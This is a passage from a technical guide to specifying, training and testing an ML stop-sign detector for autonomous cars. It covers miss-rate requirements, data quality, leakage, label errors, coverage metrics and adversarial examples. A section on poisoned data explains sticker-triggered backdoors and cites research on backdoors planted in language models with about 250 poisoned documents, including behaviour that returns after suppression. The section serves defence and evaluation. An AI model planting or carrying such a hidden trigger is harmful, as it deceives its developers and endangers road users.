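Whether misses are independent depends on their cause. Salay and colleagues treat position errors caused by rain as independent from frame to frame, but errors caused by a reflective surface recur because the surface stays the same. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) describes detections at nearby moments as highly correlated. A team should therefore assume that misses cluster unless it can show otherwise. The frame score won't reveal the problem, because a detector that permanently misses one sign in 1,000, five times the illustrative limit,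 scores only about 0.1 percentage points lower.

The 95% requirement also gives every frame equal weight. Suppose a car brakes from 20 metres a second and waits five seconds at the line with the sign still in view. It records about 120 frames within 80 metres of the sign. The detector may miss 5% of these, or six frames, so it could miss all six that arrive before the car has to brake and still meet the requirement.

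Pai uses a more careful calculation, but it has the same weakness. The aircraft's software examines 12 frames and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. If the network misses 10% of frames independently, the chance of too few detections is about 1 in 20,000, which is within the per-sign limit of 1 in 5,000. Pai acknowledges that successive frames are not independent, but argues that the assumption is acceptable for setting requirements as long as engineers verify them with realistic, correlated data. That verification is adequate only if it covers the per-sign limit as well as the per-frame limit. A network that misses every frame of one sign in ten can meet the 10% per-frame limit, yet it misses signs 500 times as often as the per-sign limit allows.

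Shahbeigi and colleagues allow for correlation by letting the chance of error grow over 143 frames. Their calculation requires an accuracy of at least 97.3% per frame, but they settle on 88.9%, citing offline test results and other safeguards in the system. The lower figure allows four times as many errors, and they give no numbers to show that the safeguards compensate for the extra ones. Their treatment of failures that recur whenever a certain input appears is sounder. Such failures can persist with certainty, so developers have to eliminate them instead of assigning them a probability.

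Their template for requirements is also useful. It has places for the context, the quantity measured, the threshold, the number of inputs, the permitted probability of failure and the confidence required. An illustrative replacement for the 95% rule would be:

> At speeds up to 20 metres a second, in each weather and light condition in the ODD, the detector shall find a stop sign in at least three of the last six frames before the car must brake, for all but 1 in 5,000 signs, with 95% confidence.

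This version is much more expensive to test, because each sign counts once however many frames show it.

### What a single score can hide

ML developers don't usually measure a detector in metres or missed signs. Hawkins therefore combines the three safety requirements into one performance requirement, a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90 for stop signs. The score combines several simpler measures:

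```
IoU       = area where two boxes overlap / area they cover together
precision = correct boxes / all boxes reported
recall    = correct boxes / all real signs
AP        = area under the curve of precision against recall
mAP       = average of AP over the classes of sign
```

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how much the box drawn by the detector overlaps the box drawn by a person. A detection counts as correct if its label is right and its IoU exceeds a set limit, often 0.5. The detector gives each box a confidence score. As testers lower the score needed to report a box, recall rises and precision usually falls, which traces the precision-recall curve. A perfect detector has an average precision (AP) of 1. Some versions of mean average precision (mAP) also average over several IoU limits, so a complete requirement must state which version applies.

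Hawkins notes that the team must justify an AP of 0.90 as sufficient for all three safety requirements, but it isn't sufficient for the one on missed signs. Suppose a detector never reports a false sign but can't find 10% of the signs at any confidence setting. Its precision stays at 1 until recall reaches 0.90, so its AP is 0.90 and it passes, even though it finds signs in only 90% of frames and the safety requirement was 95%.

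Location has a similar gap. If a box is 10% too small in each direction but lies inside the correct one, the IoU is 0.81, which passes the usual threshold. A system that judges distance by apparent size would then overestimate the distance to a sign 80 metres away by almost nine metres, when the limit is 1.2 metres. Hawkins proposes to show that boxes which fail on IoU also break the distance limit, but safety depends on the converse, that every box which breaks the distance limit also fails on IoU.

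Averaging over classes can hide even more. The images in the BSI example contain 43 classes of sign. A detector with an AP of 0.92 on 42 of them and 0.10 on stop signs would still have an mAP of 0.90. Hawkins avoids this by applying the requirement to stop signs alone, but a developer who reports the usual average over all classes would reintroduce the problem. The score also doesn't reflect how bad each mistake is. As Hawkins and colleagues point out, reading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is worse than reading it as 30 mph, though both count as misclassifications.

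A second ML requirement extends the score to difficult conditions:

| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Part of sign obscured | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to sign | None, minor, severe |

These levels make 1,728 combinations, although some, such as bright light in dense fog, may never occur. Before testing, the team has to define "high" fog, perhaps as visibility below 100 metres, and "severe" damage. It also has to say whether the 0.90 applies to each condition or to all the images together. If 2% of the images have high fog, a detector that fails on all of them could still pass when all the images are scored together.

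Salay and colleagues recommend risk-aware metrics instead. These count only errors that can contribute to a particular hazard, and the team calculates them separately for each driving situation and each condition that affects perception. For the stop-sign detector, one such metric would be the share of signs missed before the braking point in heavy fog. This gives the team many numbers instead of a single mAP score, but it can trace each one to a way the car might crash. mAP is still convenient for comparing candidate models during development.

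### When nobody can fully specify the right answer

All these measures require someone to be able to say what the right answer is. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, describe "pedestrian" as an inherently unspecifiable concept. A definition would have to settle whether it includes a child on a scooter or a driver leaning out of a parked car. People don't have a precise definition in mind either. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average matched their own earlier labels only 81% of the time.

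Stop signs are easier, because regulations fix their design. Even so, somebody has to decide whether the detector should report a stop sign on the back of a lorry, or one that the wind has turned to face another road.

One response is to use human performance as the benchmark. Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe research based on the rule that if a driver can recognise an object in a distorted image, the network should too. This gives testers a right answer to check against without needing a definition. Hawkins applies the idea to fog, where the detector must spot stop signs at least as well as a competent human driver.

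A competent driver in dense fog may spot a sign only 30 metres away, but will also have slowed down. A car that detects the sign at the same distance but keeps its speed is more dangerous than the driver. A detector that matches people in fog may also fail the mAP requirement there, because people might not reach 0.90 themselves. Even if the detector and people perform equally well on average, they may make different errors, because cars that share a model may all miss the same sign. A fair comparison between the detector and human drivers therefore needs a stated group of drivers, the same viewing conditions and a separate check for signs that people spot easily but the network misses.

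Another response is partial specification, which means writing down properties that any right answer must have. For the stop-sign detector, these might include:

- A sign detected at 60 metres is still detected at 50 metres unless something blocks the view.
- A slight darkening of the image does not change the label.
- The estimated position of a fixed sign does not jump between frames.

Testers can check the last two without labelling the images, which makes them practical to apply to many hours of video. They can't replace the limit on missed signs, because a detector that never reported any sign would satisfy all three.

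If even a partial specification leaves too much undefined, the team can narrow the ODD or give the task to another component. For example, a carmaker that can't specify how to treat hand-held stop signs could keep its cars away from roadworks.

The team should validate the requirements before training a network to meet them. Hawkins and colleagues recommend expert review and simulation. In a simulation, engineers can replace the network with a program that makes as many errors as the requirements allow. For the 95% rule, they could have the program miss every frame of one sign in twenty and watch the simulated car drive through those junctions.

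## Checking the training and test data

Requirements affect a network's training only through the data. For example, a requirement that a sign detector work in fog has no effect unless the team supplies foggy images with the signs labeled. In conventional software, a programmer who finds a gap in the specification can ask its author what to do. Training has no such step, so the team has to look for gaps in the data beforehand.

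The data therefore partly specifies what the network should do, and an error in it can do as much harm as a wrong requirement. Such an error is also harder to spot, because a reviewer can read ten pages of requirements but not check 50,000 images. To address this, Hawkins writes requirements for the data itself, based on four criteria. Relevance is how well the data represents the roads and equipment the detector will meet in use. Accuracy is how correct the labels and the boxes around the signs are. Balance concerns the number of samples in each class of sign. Completeness is how fully the samples of each class cover the conditions, such as rain and fog, that the detector has to handle.

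| Criterion | Requirement for the detector's data | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images represent those from the car's own camera | Compare the two cameras' performance and resolution |
| Relevance | All signs shown are signs found on UK roads | Find and remove images of other signs |
| Accuracy | Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Train the labellers and inspect a random sample of boxes |
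| Balance | Every sign in the UK regulations has the same number of samples | Count the classes, merge rare ones and drop surplus images |
| Completeness | Samples exist for each viable combination of the six listed conditions | Sort images by condition and add synthetic ones where there are too few |

### German roads, another camera and synthetic rain

The data set contains about 52,000 images of signs on German roads, divided into 43 classes. Removing the signs that the UK doesn't use leaves only relevant ones, but UK signs with no German equivalent are still missing. The UK regulations define far more than 43 signs, so the data set fails the balance requirement as written. Merging the rare wildlife warnings into one class makes the number of images per class more even, but the detector then can't distinguish warnings for different animals. This is harmless only if the car should respond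 to all of them in the same way.

Stop signs transfer better than most signs because both countries use a red octagon with the word STOP, but the surroundings differ. British traffic keeps left, so the sign usually appears on the left of the image instead of the right. The carmaker has to measure how much such differences matter on UK images, because it can't easily look this up. *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (2021) reported no earlier systematic comparison of how well machines read different sign designs.

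Hawkins accepts a different camera because it has the same resolution and comparable performance. This check leaves out the camera's position on the vehicle, which the requirement also covers. A better check would be to mount both cameras on the car, drive past the same signs and compare the detector's results.

Too few images showed heavy rain, so the team added synthetic ones, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain. The team inspects a random sample of the AI-generated images, but a person can only judge whether an image looks like rain, not whether it affects the network as real rain does. Real rain leaves drops on the lens, and lorries throw up spray. If the synthetic images lack these effects and the test images come from the same generator, the detector may pass its rain tests but fail in real heavy rain. Testing it on a few hundred real frames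 of heavy rain, kept out of training, would show whether the score on synthetic rain predicts the score on real rain.

Hawkins doesn't name the data set, but its size and number of classes match the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) describe in *Man vs. Computer*. If this is the source, the data set has further gaps. The benchmark comes from about ten hours of daytime video, so it has no night scenes, although the detector has to work in the dark. Its images are also cropped closely around each sign, so a network trained only on them never has to find a sign in a full frame or ignore an advertising board.

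### More combinations than images

Completeness is the hardest criterion to meet. Each combination of the six conditions in the detector's robustness requirement has to appear for every class of sign:

```
combinations     = 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728
cells to fill    = 1,728 × 43 classes    = 74,304
images available = about 52,000
images per cell  = 0.7
```

Even if every image fell in a different cell, more than 22,000 cells would be empty. The real number would be much higher, because most driving footage shows ordinary weather and undamaged signs. Hawkins requires the data to cover only viable combinations, but 30% of the cells would have to be impossible for each of the rest to have even one image. The team also sets aside 20% of the images for internal testing, and those 10,400 images can cover at most 14% of the cells.

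Looking only at stop signs doesn't help, because a balanced set has about 1,200 images per class, fewer than the 1,728 combinations. The shortage is worse in the German benchmark, whose 51,840 images show only about 1,700 physical signs in 30 frames each, or about 40 signs per class. The car passed each sign once, in whatever weather there was that day, so the images of one class can't cover many more than 40 combinations.

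Pairwise coverage is a compromise from software testing. It requires every pair of levels from two different conditions, such as high fog and a half-hidden sign, to appear in at least one image, but not every combination of all six conditions. The six conditions have 183 such pairs. One image covers 15 of them, and a well-chosen set of 20 images can cover them all. Doing this for each of the 43 classes takes 860 images, which a team could collect or stage.

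A pairwise set leaves many combinations of three or more conditions untested. There are 847 three-way combinations, and each image covers 20, so 20 images cover at most 400. The set might omit an image with fog, low light and a partly hidden sign together, which Hawkins gives as an example of a particularly challenging mix. A team should ask experts for such cases and add them individually. It also needs far more than one image per pair, because a single success in high fog is almost no evidence of how often the detector fails there.

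### Judging whether data is representative

A team also has to know whether conditions appear in the data about as often as they do on the road, a property called representativeness. The European aviation regulator, EASA, commissioned a two-year project called Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), partly to find ways of assessing completeness and representativeness. Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the project, and EASA plans to use the findings in its rulemaking (EASA, 2024).

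In the project's executive summary, Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues report that most of the methods and tools were not designed to address these two properties directly. None of those they tested could isolate even some of the factors that influence the properties. The methods helped to structure an assessment, but their results were "fuzzy" and needed expert analysis. The properties are hard to estimate objectively because doing so requires knowing the full range and distribution of what the system will encounter.

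EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable* tests how well a set of air traffic radio recordings, meant for a speech transcription system, represents real speakers. Women supplied 25% of the samples, against a reference figure of 4.9% of pilots, controllers and maintenance technicians worldwide, so the data failed that check. Among pilots alone, the share of women was 5.6%, close to the reference of about 5%. The recordings contained 67 accents, but the researchers could not make a meaningful comparison because they found no figures for the accents heard in real air traffic. The report presents these results as a demonstration of the method, not a verdict on the data.

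The failed check may not be a defect, because a system trained on recordings with only 5% women might transcribe women badly. Belkacem and colleagues describe a necessary trade-off in which developers over-represent rare cases so that a model can learn them. Likewise, the detector's balance requirement is for as many samples of rare signs as of common ones. Hawkins adds that the independent verification data should not be balanced in this way.

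The final deliverable describes data quality management as immature and advises developers to combine several methods, before and after training. Developers should also document their reasoning so that experts can review it. For the stop-sign detector, the carmaker could create the missing reference by visiting a random sample of UK stop signs and recording how many are damaged or partly hidden.

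### Splitting the data and finding leaks

A test measures generalisation only if its images are new to the network. Leakage occurs when test images, or near copies of them, are also in the training data. Hawkins sets aside 20% of the images in each class but doesn't explain how the team chose them. If the team chose them at random from a set with 30 frames of each sign, nearly every test image would have other frames of the same sign in the training data. The detector could then score well by memorising particular signs and their backgrounds. Stallkamp and colleagues avoided this by keeping all images of a sign in the same subset.

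A sound procedure for the detector would be:

1. Group all frames of the same physical sign, using the car's recorded position.
2. Merge groups that contain near-identical images.
3. Put every synthetic or altered copy in the group of its source image.
4. Assign whole groups to training or testing, with similar proportions of each class.
5. Calculate the leakage rate, which is the share of test images that have a group mate in training.

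Grouping images by sign may still be too lenient, because neighbouring signs from one drive share the same light and weather. Assigning whole days or routes to either the training set or the test set is stricter.

Many published data sets were prepared without such a procedure. Two older studies show how bad leakage can get. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2023) examined data sets of vehicle licence plates. In two common splits of one set, 46.9% and 67.6% of the test images had duplicates in the training data, and in a much larger set the figure was 19.1%. *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets* (2023) found that 93% of a mapping challenge's official test images were also in its training set.

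Newer work searches for near-duplicate images more systematically. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a set of images of data-centre hardware, uses a perceptual hash, a short code that changes little when an image changes little. An image joins a group if its 64-bit code differs from that of the group's central image in at most six bits. With a random split, 75% of the test images would have had an image from the same group in the training set. Keeping each group entirely in one set reduces this to zero, but near-duplicates that the grouping missed can still appear in both sets. For example, two images whose codes differ by only three bits can be in different groups if one is within six bits of a central image and the other is not.

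*Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026), which covers data sets of software converted into images, avoids that gap by putting images A, B and C in one group if A resembles B and B resembles C. The paper also describes two Android apps on opposite sides of a published split. Their files had different checksums but their images were identical, so comparing checksums would have missed the leak. For road signs, even a good image comparison can't replace the first step above, because a sign looks different at 80 metres than at 10.

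### Auditing the labels

Labelling errors harm both training and testing. If labellers leave a distant stop sign unmarked in the training data, the network learns to treat such signs as background. In the test data, the same omission hides a failure, because a miss is counted only if the sign was labelled. Suppose labellers overlook 1% of the stop signs in the test data, the small and half-hidden ones, and the detector misses exactly those. Its measured miss rate is zero, but its true rate is 1 in 100, 50 times the illustrative limit of 1 in 5,000.

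Error rates of this size are common. In 2025, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues checked the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a widely used set of street scenes, for *From Label Error Detection to Correction*. At least 18% were missing or inaccurate. The follow-up, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* by Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), covers more classes and four data sets:

| Data set | All visible objects: no label | Large, clear objects: no label | Large, clear objects: misplaced box | Large, clear objects: wrong class |
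|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 41.5% | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Pascal VOC | 18.6% | 2.4% | 4.1% | 0.1% |
| COCO | 13.1% | 7.3% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

The first column comes from experts who counted every visible object in a sample of images. It overstates carelessness in KITTI, because the dataset's makers deliberately left some regions unlabelled. The other columns give errors as a share of the original labels and include only objects at least 40 pixels high on which annotators largely agreed. Missing labels are the main problem overall, but among these larger objects misplaced boxes are more common in three of the four sets. Both kinds of error matter for the detector. With the camera assumed earlier, a stop sign is at least 40 pixels high only within about 31 metres, so many of the signs the detector has to find are smaller than the objects in these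 columns.

These results expose a weakness in Hawkins's accuracy check. Inspecting a random sample of boxes can reveal badly drawn boxes but not signs that have no box. To find those signs, auditors have to sample whole images and search them again.

The 2026 procedure is a good model for this. Annotators first mark every possible object with a point, in three rounds, each time seeing the earlier marks and adding what is missing. Other annotators draw a box around each point, and at least 11 people then judge what each box contains. Their answers form a soft label, such as "80% pedestrian", which preserves real ambiguity. Finally, experts search a sample of images for missing objects. Even with this procedure, they found that the new labels omitted between 3.8% and 11.6% of objects.

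Automatic tools can reduce the work of an audit by flagging places where a trained detector disagrees with the labels. In the 2025 study, though, the best of them missed up to 66% of the errors. The later study found that tools that do well on artificial errors do poorly on real ones. It also found that correcting the labels changed the detectors' scores but mostly not their ranking. Imperfect labels may therefore be good enough for choosing between two models, but not for showing that one of them meets a fixed threshold.

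### Poisoned data and inherited weights

The checks so far are for accidental errors. An attacker who can add to the training data may also poison it deliberately, for example with images of stop signs that have a small yellow sticker on them and are labelled as speed limit signs. The aim is to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger, here the sticker, is present. Tests in which no sign has a sticker would not reveal the backdoor.

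A large amount of clean training data does not protect a model against poisoning. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which about 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor in language models of very different sizes, however much clean text the training data contained. It also reports experiments comparing models trained on poisoned examples alone with models trained on the same examples mixed with similar clean ones. These show that clean data can strengthen an attack.

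One of the models was a small network that reads handwritten digits, with a mark in the corner of the image as the trigger. After training on the poisoned set alone, it misread 9.8% of marked digits from classes that had not been poisoned. With clean, correctly labelled images added to the training set, it misread 60.5% of these digits but almost no unmarked ones. The mark controlled the poisoned classes with or without the clean data, so adding clean data spread the backdoor to the other classes. Adding clean data also gave two small language models hidden behaviours that the poisoned examples alone had barely produced.

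Clarke and colleagues tentatively suggest that because every poisoned example contains the trigger, a model trained only on those examples cannot learn whether the odd behaviour goes with the trigger or with the task as a whole. Adding clean examples of the same task, without the trigger, would let it learn the difference. The effect requires a minimum number of poisoned examples and clean data that resembles them, and nobody has yet tested for it in the initial training of large language models. Even so, it means that testing new data separately is not enough. A carmaker that trains a trial model on a supplier's images and finds nothing wrong would also have to train a model on those images combined with its own, and test it on inputs that include possible triggers.

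Weights can carry a backdoor too. To save time and computing, Hawkins starts from the weights of a network used earlier in an autonomous truck, on the grounds that the driving scenes are similar. The five data requirements don't cover the truck's images, which helped set those weights. Further training on clean images may not remove a backdoor. Clarke and colleagues describe research on language models in which similar training suppressed bad behaviour on ordinary prompts, but the behaviour returned when a prompt resembled the original training material.

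Provenance records are the main defence against material of unknown origin. EASA's data quality requirements include the ability to determine where data came from, trace it through every processing step and protect it from corruption in storage. With such records and a checksum for each file, a team can show that nobody has altered an image since it arrived, but not that the image was trustworthy when it arrived. If a supplier later turns out to be compromised, the team can find every model that used its images and retrain without them.

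Screening can find wrong labels, duplicates and triggers that someone has thought to look for, but it can't prove that no other trigger exists. Some attacks use only correctly labelled images, so even a perfect label audit would miss them. Removing features that identify a source, such as a supplier's watermark, might prevent those features from becoming triggers, though Clarke and colleagues have not tested this. The carmaker can ask for records of the data originally used to train the truck's weights. If there are none, it can start from random weights instead, which takes more computing but uses only data that the team has been able to check.

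## Testing the trained model

Once training has produced some candidate models, the team tests them in this order:

1. The developers run internal tests to choose one candidate.
2. A separate team tests that model on independent verification data.
3. The same team breaks the results down by condition, such as fog or darkness.
4. It runs stress tests, which make conditions worse until the model fails.
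5. Engineers install the model in the car and test the whole system in simulation and in the field.

For the stop-sign detector, Hawkins trains many candidates, keeps those that meet both ML requirements on the internal test data, and picks a Pareto-optimal one, meaning that no other candidate misses fewer signs without raising more false alarms. Several candidates may qualify, so someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed sign.

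People who took no part in development then create the verification data, which includes extra images at the extremes of each condition. Hawkins and colleagues recommend more independence for more critical models, so a different team or organisation may do the verification. They also require a log of how the testers kept the data from the developers.

The additional difficult images are another reason to report a separate result for each condition. Suppose a detector finds 99% of signs in clear weather and 70% in fog. If a fifth of the verification images show fog, it finds 93% of signs overall, but on roads where only 2% of signs appear in fog, it would find 98%.

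### Why a reused test set flatters the model

Choosing the highest-scoring of many candidate models favours those that were lucky on the test. Suppose 50 candidates would each find 95% of signs on the road, and the developers test them all on the same 1,000 signs. Chance gives the scores a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. If the candidates' errors are independent, the best will score about 96.5%, but it will still find only about 95% of new signs. Candidates trained on the same data make many of the same mistakes, which shrinks this effect but doesn't remove it.

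Developers also learn from the test images. If they see that the detector missed one sign behind a branch, they can add images of signs behind similar branches to the training data until the detector finds that sign, without making it better at finding signs behind lamp posts. Hawkins and colleagues withhold verification data from developers for this reason.

Verification data also loses its value with repeated use. Suppose an inadequate model has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the team trains and tests ten inadequate versions, and their chances of passing are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The testers should therefore record every attempt, give developers only a general description of each failure, and use fresh data for the final decision.

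### Testing without knowing the right answer

Metamorphic testing applies a partial specification to unlabelled video by checking how the output changes when the input changes in a known way. For example, if a detector finds a stop sign in an image, it should still find the sign after testers add light haze.

Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, a method for testing image classifiers, simulate haze with a simple formula:

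```
new pixel = (1 − h) × old pixel + h × haze colour
```

The setting *h* runs from 0, which leaves the image unchanged, to 1, which turns it into a solid block of colour. When *h* is 0.1 and the haze is light grey with a brightness of 0.8, the sign's red background rises from 0.10 to 0.17 in the green channel and its white letters fall from 0.90 to 0.89. The difference between them shrinks from 0.80 to 0.72, so a driver could still read the sign easily.

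The test then has four steps:

1. Run the detector on an unlabelled frame and save every stop-sign box.
2. Add haze at 0.1 and run the detector again.
3. For each saved box, look for a new stop-sign box that overlaps it with an IoU of at least 0.5.
4. Record a failure if there is none.

Every failure exposes an error, because either the detector missed a real sign in the haze or its first detection was a false alarm. A person has to check only the failures to find out which. A pass proves much less, because a detector that mistakes the same advertising board for a stop sign both times also passes, and the test ignores signs that the detector never found. The haze must also be light enough that the detector should clearly still find the sign, since at a setting of 0.9 a driver might lose sight of it too.

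*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes two similar tests that researchers have built for other driving tasks. DeepTest checks predicted steering angles on altered images, and DeepRoad uses generative AI to add rain or snow to road scenes.

Differential testing compares several models on the same input. If one network steers left and the others steer right, at least one of them is probably wrong. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) automated this comparison. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left at a bend, but turned right and hit the guardrail when the image was slightly darker. The method can't find an error that all the models share, which is a serious limitation if they learned from the same data.

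### Neuron coverage

DeepXplore also introduced neuron coverage, a measure of how much of a network a set of tests exercises:

```
neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test
                  / all neurons
```

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the activation threshold. In a six-neuron example from Harel-Canada and colleagues, the same input gives 67% coverage with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75.

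Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that a set of tests activates above a chosen threshold. It is modelled on statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that its tests run. Pei and colleagues reason that tests which leave a neuron inactive may leave some of the network's behaviour unexplored. They imagine a network that mistakes a face for a car only when the neurons for "nose" and "red" are both active. Random photographs would seldom show a red nose, so they would seldom reveal the error. The analogy with statement coverage is loose, because a neuron below the threshold can still influence the output, whereas a statement that never runs has no effect on the result.

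DeepXplore found thousands of errors, but it searched for inputs that both raised coverage and made models disagree, so it was unclear how much the coverage goal had helped. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the errors were probably found through the deliberate search for inputs that fool the network.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested coverage more directly. They added a term to two standard attack methods that pushed coverage up, then generated 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks. They compared coverage with three properties that a good test set should have, and obtained 64 results for each:

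| Property | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors | 2 | 33 |
| Realistic images | 1 | 44 |
| Even spread of predicted classes | 3 | 21 |

Raising coverage therefore tended to produce stranger images and fewer successful attacks. The experiment did not cover ordinary mistakes on ordinary photographs, but *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) cites studies that found no significant correlation between such mistakes and coverage.

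A better formula might not solve the problem. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that high coverage may only mean that the test data shares the training data's biases. If no training image showed a snow-covered sign, the network may have no neurons that respond to one, and a test set without snow could still reach full coverage.

Defenders of coverage replied that earlier researchers had measured the wrong thing. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) measure coverage by layer, using how widely the outputs of a layer's neurons vary, separately and together. They report that this measure, called NLC, correlates strongly with the diversity of a test set and shows promise for finding errors. In a more limited defence, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that retraining networks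 on images from standard attacks did not repair the defects that coverage-driven tests had found, so coverage-driven tests may reveal errors that the attacks miss.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, found a basic flaw in NLC, which is that adding tests can lower it. If two tests make a neuron output +10 and −10, the variance, which NLC uses to measure coverage, is 100. Adding tests that give +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues had proposed ignoring any test that lowers the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling the same images lowered NLC by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

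The latest evidence comes from *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), which tested language models on text altered to cause errors and text altered by harmless noise. The error-causing text added only 0.32% more coverage, so coverage rose mainly because the inputs were new. Coverage did better at measuring diversity, ranking test sets correctly in 26 of 33 configurations. Kim and colleagues, however, argue that diversity is a poor standard for judging coverage. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, lists the link between coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem. A carmaker could reasonably use low coverage as a warning that its test images are repetitive, but should not treat high coverage as a reason to release the detector.

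### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gets it wrong. Attackers find such inputs with the same mathematics that trains the network, but they leave the weights alone and change the pixels to increase the error. A common method, projected gradient descent, works as follows:

1. Calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the error.
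2. Move every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error.
3. Trim the changes so that no pixel has moved further than a set limit.
4. Repeat until the network gives a wrong answer or the allotted steps run out.

Testers use the attack to measure robust accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly both before and after the attack. If a network gets 950 of 1,000 signs right and the attack changes 400 of those answers, its accuracy is 95% but its robust accuracy is 55%. Robust accuracy is meaningful only when reported with the attack used and the limit on pixel changes.

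A stop-sign detector needs a modified test because an attacker might try to make it miss a sign or detect one that isn't there. Few attackers can alter the pixels inside a car's camera, but anyone can put a sticker on a sign, so the testers should also print patterns, attach them to real signs and film them from different distances and angles.

Surviving an attack doesn't prove that a network is robust, because the attack tries only some of the permitted changes and a better one may succeed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine recently published defences and found that seven depended on disrupting the calculation in step 1, which makes an attack fail even though harmful changes still exist. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. Ruling out every harmful change within the limit requires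 a mathematical proof.

Researchers use a standard group of attacks called AutoAttack to make results comparable. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) raised the record for robust accuracy to 74% on CIFAR-10, a set of small images of ten kinds of object. The attacks could change each pixel by only about 3% of its range, which people would barely see. The network classifies about 94% of the unaltered images correctly, so the attacks make it misclassify about a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right.

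Resistance to tiny pixel changes is also a poor predictor of resistance to weather. Paterson and colleagues tested two small networks on the same image of a speed-limit sign. The smallest pixel change that could fool each network was 0.002, but one withstood haze up to a setting of 0.45 and the other only up to 0.23.

### High scores for the wrong reasons

A network can pass its tests by shortcut learning, relying on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the data but not in use. Zech and colleagues (2018) describe a well-known case in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They trained a network on X-rays from two hospitals and measured the chance that it would rank a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. The chance was 0.93 on new images from the same hospitals but 0.82 on images from a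 third hospital system.

Pneumonia appeared in about 34% of the images from one of the two training hospitals and 1% of those from the other. Zech and colleagues showed that a network could identify which hospital an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking patients by hospital alone would score 0.86. The ordinary test did not reveal this shortcut because its images came from the same two hospitals, where the shortcut worked.

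The stop-sign detector could learn a similar shortcut. In its German training images, signs usually stand on the right of the road, so it might depend on that position. German test images would not expose this, but British ones would, because signs there usually stand on the left.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained the same image classifier repeatedly, changing only the random numbers used in training. The resulting networks had almost identical scores on the standard test but differed much more on degraded images, such as pixelated ones. The performance of networks trained to detect eye disease also varied more on images from a type of camera absent from their training data. Many different networks can fit the same data equally well, and the standard test score doesn't show which one training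 has produced. A carmaker therefore has to run its stress tests on the exact weights it plans to release, and run them again whenever it retrains.

Newer models still rely on shortcuts. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested leading AI models, including GPT-5, on medical questions with images. The models often chose the right answer even after the researchers removed the images, and trivial rewording could change their answers. The carmaker can run a similar check by editing the stop sign out of a picture of a junction. If the detector still detects a sign, it is relying on the surroundings.

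A network can score well on a robustness test without recognising what is in the image. Paterson and colleagues found that haze seemed to have almost no effect on how accurately networks classified one type of speed-limit sign. The networks gave that label to a solid block of haze colour, so their answers for those signs were scored as correct even when nothing was visible.

### The detector in haze

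Hawkins used DeepCert to find how much haze the stop-sign detector could withstand. The selected model kept the required mAP of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5. DeepCert finds the limit for each image by repeatedly halving the range, for example testing 0.5 and then 0.25 or 0.75. Paterson and colleagues caution that passing a test at one setting doesn't guarantee that a network would pass at every lower one.

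It is also unclear which network produced the result. Hawkins calls the selected model 3b, and one of the classifiers in the original DeepCert experiments has the same name. That classifier sorted small images, already cropped around the sign, into seven speed limits. If the published haze curve comes from those experiments, it doesn't show whether a detector can find a stop sign in a full camera frame.

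If the curve does describe the detector, the next question is how much real fog a setting of 0.5 represents. The formula spreads haze evenly over the image, but real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. In a standard simplified model of fog, the light that reaches the camera from an object falls exponentially with distance, and "visibility" is the distance at which 5% remains. This gives a rough conversion:

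```
equivalent haze setting = 1 − 0.05^(distance / visibility)
```

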